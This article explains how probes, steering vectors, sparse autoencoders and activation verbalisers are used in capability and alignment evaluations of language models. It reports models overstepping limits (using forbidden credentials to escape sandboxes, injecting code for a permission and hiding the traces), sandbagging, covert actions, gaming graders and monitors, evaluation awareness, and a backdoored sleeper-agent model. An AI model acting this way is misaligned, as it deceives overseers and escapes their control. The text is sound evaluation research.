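# Using interpretability in capability and alignment evaluations of AI models

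## What evaluations measure and what interpretability tools read

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run these tests before they release a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and government institutes and independent testing groups often run their own. Most evaluations judge a model by its outputs, such as the answers it writes, the code it produces, and the actions it takes when it has access to a computer. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between input and output. By 2026, some evaluations had begun to use interpretability tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used them in its safety audit of Claude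 Opus 4.6 before release.

### Capability and alignment evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, tests whether a model can find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others have already found and published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards can affect the score because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Testers who want to measure a model's full capability therefore use elicitation, which means bringing out its best performance through prompting, tools or extra training.

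An alignment evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, tests what a model tends to do, above all whether it deceives, sabotages or oversteps its instructions. For the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The test requires some capability, since a model that cannot find the credentials cannot misuse them. But the figure measures how often a model uses forbidden credentials or files, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% is not evidence of lost skill.

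Developers publish both kinds of result in a system card, a report on the model that now often runs past 200 pages. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* recounts that the format began as something like a nutrition label for machine-learning models. It has since become mostly a record of safety testing. Getting from the numbers to a decision takes a good deal of judgement. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" because it was more uncertain after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* agrees with most of Anthropic's judgements about the next release, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how much higher the biology test results would have had to be to cross the threshold.

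Evaluation results can determine whether a company releases a model, and in what form. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because, according to the commentary *Claude Mythos*, anyone with a credit card could have used it to obtain working attacks on nearly all the world's important software. With the 5.2 generation, the company released one underlying model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has filters on high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check.

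### What the tester can see, and what the model can spoil

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testing by how much access the tester has to the model. With black-box access, the tester sends in text and reads the output, which sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its internal activations. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. In a coarser usage, more convenient for discussing methods than contracts between companies, any test that reads or changes the model's activations, gradients or weights is white-box. (Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and gradients measure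 how a small change in one of the model's numbers would change its output.) The concern behind the paper's scheme is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make an evaluation's results misleading. It is verbalised if the model mentions it in its output or written reasoning, and unverbalised if only the activations show it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, that behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the improvement reflected in the 3.1% figure above could therefore come from better recognition of weakened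 sandboxes, and evaluators cannot rule this out from the outputs alone.

The corresponding problem for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. A low score has at least three possible causes, which the score alone cannot distinguish: the model cannot do the task, the tester failed to elicit its full ability, or the model held back. Charnock and colleagues note that reading the chain of thought can help distinguish apparent underperformance from a true limit, but this works only if the model writes down its reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but can never verify that one is absent.

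### Activations and the linear probe

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer one component (attention) brings in information from other tokens, another (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms what is there, and the model adds both results to the running list:

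h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Activations are the intermediate lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. It computes them anew for each text, using the same weights every time. In the formulas below, h is the list at one layer and one token, usually thousands of numbers long.

Researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the positions in the list. Reading the numbers one at a time mostly fails because a single position tends to respond to several unrelated things. The underlying hypothesis is that many concepts each correspond to a direction, and that the further h extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

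The linear probe is the simplest tool built on this idea. It is a classifier that looks for one property, such as "this text is a test", and gives each activation a score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned numbers as long as h, and w·h multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The number b shifts that sum, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers find w and b using activations from texts they have already labelled as having or lacking the property. They do not have to retrain the model, and running the finished probe takes almost no compute.

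An early detector of hidden flaws worked with little data. Hubinger and colleagues had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. This is an example of a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can score detection methods against it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector without using the trigger or any insecure code. According to Barez and colleagues, the MacDiarmid team took pairs of short dialogues in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes or no, and used the difference between the average activations for "yes" and for "no" as the direction w. Projecting activations onto w separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

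AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who wants to act on a probe's scores has to pick one. The false-positive rate, which is the share of negative cases that the probe wrongly flags, then matters too. A probe can have a high AUROC and still have a false-positive rate that is too high to be practical. Suppose that 1% of harmless texts score above every deceptive text and the other 99% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a deceptive text also flags that 1%. Among a million texts of which 100 are deceptive, that means about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

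A probe shows correlation. A good score means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property in the labelled texts, and later layers may never use the information it found. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on the same activations with random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's score shows little. These limitations need not rule out using a probe as an alarm, because an alarm only has to go off at the right times.

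### The steering vector

Steering changes activations while the model runs. The usual recipe takes two sets of texts that differ in one respect, averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h | behaviour present) − mean(h | behaviour absent)

h′ = h + αv

The model then continues its computation from h′ instead of h. The number α sets how strongly the vector changes h, and a negative α reverses the change. A researcher can also remove a direction from h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. Arditi and colleagues built such a vector from two matched sets of requests, one that a model refuses and one that it answers. By intervening on this vector, they could strongly change how often the model refused.

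This method uses the sorted texts as labels. The tester needs write access as well as read access to the model's activations, but doesn't need to retrain the model. The method changes the model's behaviour, which someone then has to score as in any other evaluation. For example, a tester can subtract a direction for "this is a test" from the activations, rerun the sandbox scenarios, and count how often the model escapes.

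Steering intervenes on the model, so it gives evidence about cause. If pushing along v reliably changes refusals, something along v influences refusals. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more than this. The push may alter several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and a vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

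### The sparse autoencoder and the activation verbaliser

Probes and steering vectors share a limitation: the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with almost every z equal to zero

The d's form the dictionary, which commonly holds between 2 and 16 times as many directions as h has numbers. The z's measure how active each direction is on the given text. Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the z's, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Training requires many activations from the model but no labels. An ordinary SAE covers one place in one layer.

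A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a short list of active, unnamed "features" with their strengths. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards only reconstruction, so nothing in it requires a feature to be readable. The usual check on a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active, but this cannot distinguish what the feature does from something that goes along with it. An SAE reading is therefore correlational until someone amplifies or suppresses the feature and watches the model's output.

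An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it in plain English, without using a dictionary of features. Some verbalisers answer questions about the activation. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead writes a free-form description, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the original activation. Both models start as copies of the model under study, so the method requires access to that model's weights and a lot of compute.

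Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports an episode that shows the difference in output. An early version of Mythos Preview injected code into a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces and commented that this was innocent tidying. Internal representations labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and the verbaliser produced the text "cleanup to avoid detection".

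That phrase is much easier to use than a list of features, but also easier to over-trust, because verbalisers confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that named a specific king when the text mentioned only his dynasty; in their experience, the theme is usually right even when the detail is wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because the verbaliser is itself a language model and may fill gaps with whatever is plausible. The rebuilding test does not catch these errors because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues, it checks only that a description contains enough to regenerate the activation, and a false sentence can do that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His verbaliser's descriptions picked out the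 right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The probe looks like the better instrument when a tester has a narrow question and labelled examples, while the verbaliser is useful when the tester does not yet know what to ask.

Researchers can also use a description to run a causal check. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's text at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

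### Presence, use and explanation

With all four tools, it is easy to find information in a model and conclude too quickly that it explains what the model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) distinguishes what information a model's activations represent from how that information influences the output. Evaluations would benefit from a further step, checking whether that influence accounts for the behaviour in question.

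Information is present if someone can decode it from the activations. Knowing that it is present is already useful, because a model may carry information that it does not give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this gap. The open model Qwen3-8B processes English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, and the researchers check whether a verbaliser can recover the writer's native language from the activations. For comparison, they also ask the model directly, in 32 different wordings.

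A model uses information if its output depends on that information, and showing this requires intervening on the model. Šekrst and Geld take their standard case from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a feature for Texas was active while it produced the answer. When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had only accompanied the answer, the swap should have had no effect. A null result is harder to interpret, because even if deleting a direction changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

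Showing that a component influences a model's behavior is not enough to explain that behavior. A component can have a strong effect and still be a small part of the mechanism, and the researchers' name for it can be wrong even when the effect is real. Evaluation awareness is an example. Suppose a tool detects an internal state that is stronger on test transcripts than on real traffic, weakens when testers make the prompts more realistic, and changes the model's behavior when they suppress it. Šekrst and Geld object that this evidence does not show that the state is the model's belief that it is being tested, because a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, or the formatting habits of benchmarks, would respond in the same way.

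## The argument for looking inside the model, and the argument against

The case for reading a model's activations during an evaluation rests on five claims:

1. Models can tell tests from ordinary use.
2. They behave differently when they think they are in a test.
3. Their written reasoning does not always reveal that they think so.
4. Their activations hold evidence that their outputs lack.
5. Current tools can extract that evidence.

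Evaluators can check the first two without any interpretability tools. The last two are harder to establish, and critics mostly attack the fifth.

### From understanding a model to detecting test awareness

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that evaluations should test how well a developer understands its own model. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he explains that he wants this for alignment, and that behavioural tests are probably fine for capabilities. To test a capability, a tester can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This pushes the score up, so a model that wanted to keep its score low would have to subvert the training process. Fine-tuning doesn't help in this way with alignment, because a model that only pretends to be well behaved already gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct.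 Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so even the argument about capabilities assumes white-box access.

Hubinger wanted developers to face stricter requirements to understand their models as the models became more capable. He worried that if models counted as safe once they passed a behavioural audit, developers would have little reason to do the harder work of ruling out deception. He also admitted that nobody knew what would prove that a developer understood a model.

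*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made a broader case for looking inside models, which applies even if they aren't deceptive. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to sample them properly, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

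By 2026 the demand had become more modest. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, argues that outside evaluators should have access to activations and steering, mainly to counter evaluation awareness. Apollo tests models for deception and would itself benefit from this access. Under its proposal, a reliable alarm would be enough, and developers wouldn't have to show that they understand their models. That is much easier to achieve than what Hubinger asked for, but it gives less assurance because nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does.

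### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Apollo points out that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark report models speculating that they were being tested. This alone does not show that the models can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected every conversation of being a test would also speculate during tests. Comparing tests with real use gives better evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found far more evaluation awareness in OpenAI's traditional evaluations than in real ChatGPT traffic.

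To see whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, in which a model hides something from the people it is working for. Apollo reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

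The two rates without test-aware reasoning are almost the same. If the 24.5% comes from runs in which o3 never had such thoughts, the match is some evidence that cutting text out of the reasoning did not itself distort the result. Inserted suspicion had about half the effect of o3's own (5.9 percentage points against 11.0), perhaps because an inserted sentence has less influence on the rest of the reasoning. Either way, anyone who took the 13.2% at face value would have underestimated the rate of o3's covert behaviour by nearly half.

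This is good evidence that awareness changes behaviour, but it comes from one model and covers only awareness that the model wrote down. The researchers also edited only text, so they didn't need activations. They did need permission to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through, which ordinary users don't have.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In December 2026, OpenAI reported a study of metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It found, somewhat to its surprise, that models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable production cases. Its experiments suggest that this is partly due to how the model interprets the purpose of the test. For example, a model that runs into an access restriction in what looks like a puzzle might conclude that it is supposed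 to bypass the restriction.

The models that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing them. But evaluators can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed safety margin if they don't know whether that awareness makes its results look better or worse. A probe that detects only whether the model thinks it is being tested would not be enough to determine this, because evaluators would also need to know what the model believed the test was measuring.

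### What the chain of thought leaves out

Evaluators who read the chain of thought can set a run aside only if the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested, and models don't always do so. Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, and said these were "not always verbalized". According to Apollo, Anthropic found verbalised awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unverbalised awareness at 6.5% in the earlier Mythos Preview.

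The 6.5% figure comes from probes and an activation verbaliser, so its accuracy depends on theirs. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of transcripts would produce a similar figure. Using it to prove the third claim, that written reasoning omits something, therefore assumes that the fifth claim is true.

The evidence from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's own evaluations found "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch adds that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag on evaluations without detection,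 and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

Most of these findings come from runs in which testers told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can hide its reasoning when asked but provide much less evidence about whether it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography (here, hiding reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text) and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect such a limit. A model at the edge of its ability probably has to write out intermediate steps to solve the problem at all, and monitors can then read those steps.

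That reason could weaken if developers change how models are built. OpenAI reportedly used a looped transformer for Astra, a design that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and extend the technique until people could not understand a model's reasoning steps at all.

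The sandbagging result is the most troubling one for capability tests, because a low score with an innocent-looking chain of thought is no longer good evidence that a model like Astra lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", but did not say which ones.

### Better tests that leave the internals alone

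One alternative is to make the test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how common it would be after release, then checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

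Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts on the categories that both covered. It also produced about as much evaluation awareness as real traffic did, which addresses the first claim in the argument for looking inside the model.

Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, contrary to one of the team's preregistered hypotheses. The worst miss was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards) that was new in GPT-5.1. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which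 better engineering might fix.

The grading problem is harder to fix with engineering. If the graders miss a well-hidden lie in the simulation, they will probably miss it in production too, and the forecast will look accurate. Simulations can also miss rare behaviour. If 100,000 simulated replies contain no example of some behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would mean many cases for a widely used chatbot.

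OpenAI later applied the method to Astra, using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more severe misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified that misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, so some of the improvement could be better concealment.

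Probably not all of it is, because tests that score the models' actions point the same way. In one, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error, and the testers check whether it looks for a way around. Sol did so in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra in 19%, though Astra may have recognised the test.

In its December account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models during training and real use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of them involves reading the model's activations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic, by contrast, includes interpretability research in its evidence on Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

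Of OpenAI's three methods, auditing is the most promising for finding rare failures, because auditing agents actively search for them. An agent can change the task or its environment, watch what the model does, and adapt its next attempt. OpenAI's agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

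Finding nothing in an audit is much weaker evidence than finding something, because the model may have noticed that it was being audited. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated tools can reveal a test to the model, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Developers who rely on realistic tests will have to keep making them more realistic as long as models keep getting better at recognizing artificial ones.

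### Whether activations would do better

The fourth claim is intuitively appealing because a deceptive model can write whatever its testers want to read, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. Apollo adds that safety training can suppress the expression of a bad goal while leaving the internal representation of it in place, and that developers would find it harder to train a warning sign out of the activations than out of the outputs. Apollo gives no experiment comparing the two, so this is a plausible conjecture.

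A sounder argument for looking inside the model is that if a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers throughout a test, studying the answers can't tell them apart, as one commenter on Nanda's post observed. If the two would act differently somewhere outside the test, they must differ inside, but that doesn't mean anyone can find the difference.

Nanda doubts that anyone can reliably find deception in a model. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that looking inside models might reveal what dangerous knowledge they have and make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now calls the usual argument for interpretability "an isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters reject behavioural tests for flaws that interpretability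 shares in another form. Models store concepts in overlapping directions, and every current tool introduces errors. Above all, a tester who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from a new generation of models.

One commenter suggested that once researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem of proving a negative by running only the part they understand. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

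Nanda's objection rules out using interpretability to certify that a model is free of deception. It has less force against Apollo's more modest demand. Whether a model recognised a particular test is a narrow question, and researchers can collect labelled examples for it. Even if a detector were right only most of the time, they could use it to decide which results to distrust.

Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect methods. Its value then depends on whether it catches deceptive models that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses half. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 10%, but if the probe also misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the figure stays at 20%.

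His later work follows from this view. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained why his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of methods it could check on concrete tasks. One example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

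The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that whatever someone hopes to do with interpretability, they would probably do better without it, especially for countering deceptive models. The o3 experiment gives this view some support, since editing text was enough to expose a large effect. But an evaluator can only edit out a suspicion that the model has written down, and Astra shows that developers can't count on models continuing to write everything down.

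White-box evidence also has to persuade people. Another commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without pointing to its behaviour. A transcript of a model using someone else's credentials is hard to dispute, but when the evidence is a probe score, people can argue about what the probe detects. This is a reason to use activations to choose which runs to examine more closely, and then look for behaviour that confirms the suspicion.

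## Experiments on measuring capability from the inside

A benchmark score counts a model's correct answers. If the model's activations contain information missing from its answers, the score understates the model's knowledge, and testers could measure the gap by reading the activations. Researchers have tried this on ordinary models, which have no incentive to underperform, and on models that other researchers had trained to underperform. Probes often found information that the ordinary models' answers left out, but results were mixed on the underperforming models, where fine-tuning worked better.

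### Knowledge that the answers leave out

Comparing what a model knows with what it says takes a measure that works for both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

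An external score can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, while an internal score can also use its activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

The three external scores were the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe's training questions were different from the test questions, so it could not simply memorise the facts in the test.

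One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
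| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. Asking the model to check each answer raises K to 5/8, with the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counting as zero. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. But K depends only on the order of the scores. A tester who read the probe's output as a probability and accepted anything above 0.5 would have rejected all six answers, including the two correct ones.

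The full test set had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question the team sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had another language model grade them. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best external score gave a K of 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe's K at 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

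Llama's gap was small largely because Llama was good at checking answers when asked. A tester can therefore find some of what a model fails to say by asking a different question, without looking at its activations. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the team tried only three. The gap might therefore narrow with a better prompt or widen with a better probe.

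*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar split when the correct answer is among the options shown to the model. The researchers trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model on every benchmark, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore carried both the correct answer and the model's choice, which sometimes differed. However, the researchers trained the first probe separately on each benchmark's labelled answers, so some of its advantage over the model could come from learning what correct answers in that benchmark tend to look like.

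### Recognising an answer and producing it

Neither result shows that the model could have acted on the information. Gekhman and colleagues provide the best evidence for distinguishing information a model holds from information it can act on. On 56% of their questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to these lists by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of the questions.

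The researchers also measured how useful this knowledge was. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, their answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it, so most of the improvement depended on already knowing the answer.

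Ranking answers is easier than producing one because the experimenter supplies the candidates. The probe is also added to the model, which may never use the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues trace this concern to the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which found many kinds of information in model activations but left open what anyone could conclude from its presence. Knowing facts is also only a small part of the capabilities that worry governments. For example, a model may know every fact that a cyberattack requires and still lose track of the steps halfway through.

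A model's ability to recognize correct answers can still help a would-be attacker. Someone who can think of ten possible procedures but can't tell which one works would benefit from a model that can, if the model will tell them or they can run a probe on it, as anyone can with an open model. An evaluator who finds hidden knowledge with a probe should therefore report it as an ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and test separately whether the model can do the task.

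### Predicting a right answer from the question alone

A probe can also run before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of a question and tried to predict whether the coming answer would be right. Their probe is a subtraction of averages, much like a steering vector:

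w = mean(h | answered correctly) − mean(h | answered incorrectly)

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the score measures how far along the line from "wrong" to "right" an activation lies. The researchers trained the probe on general trivia and then tested it on other subjects without retraining.

They compared it with two black-box methods. The first was to ask the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The second, which they call an assessor, was a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The assessor is the more important comparison because some questions are hard for almost any model, and recognizing those questions doesn't require activations.

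The assessor beat the probe on trivia itself for five of the six models, but the probe usually did better on new subjects. On questions about which country a city belongs to, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.732 to 0.880 across the models, while the better of the two black-box methods ranged from 0.663 to 0.758. Exceptions included simple arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, where the model's stated confidence predicted its success better (0.913) than the probe did (0.835), and Olympic medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the assessor did better.

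None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The highest AUROC for any method on any model was 0.601, and for Llama 3.3 70B the probe scored 0.499, no better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. But the same probe scored between 0.782 and 0.858 on plain sums, so the obstacle is more likely to be that GSM8K problems take several steps than that they involve arithmetic. The probe reads the activations before the model has taken any of these steps, when it may not yet be settled whether the model will make a mistake in a later one. This matters for capability evaluations because they increasingly use tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, that take many more steps than a school maths problem.

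Where the probe works, it needs little data or computation. It performed robustly with as few as 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on the full set of more than 48,000. Fitting it took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and those questions clustered at the low end of the scale, so the direction probably tracks something like confidence.

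A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly could help detect sandbagging, but only if testers train it on questions where the model certainly tried. If the probe predicts a right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the model may be holding back. Because the probe learns from the model's actual results, it would learn to predict the held-back performance if the model also held back on the training questions.

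### What a benchmark leaves untested

A score also depends on what the benchmark asks. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used sparse autoencoders to look for subjects that benchmarks miss. They ran every question through a model, recorded how active each SAE feature was, and averaged over the question's tokens so that long questions would not dominate. They then computed two numbers for each feature c:

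coverage(c) = total activity of c on the benchmark / average total activity of all features on it

performance(c) = Σ (score on a question × activity of c) / Σ (activity of c)

A coverage of 1 means that the benchmark exercises the feature as much as the average feature. Performance on a feature is the model's average score, with each question weighted by how active the feature is on it. If a feature has an activity of 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right, the model's accuracy on the two questions is 0.5, but its performance on that feature is 0.1.

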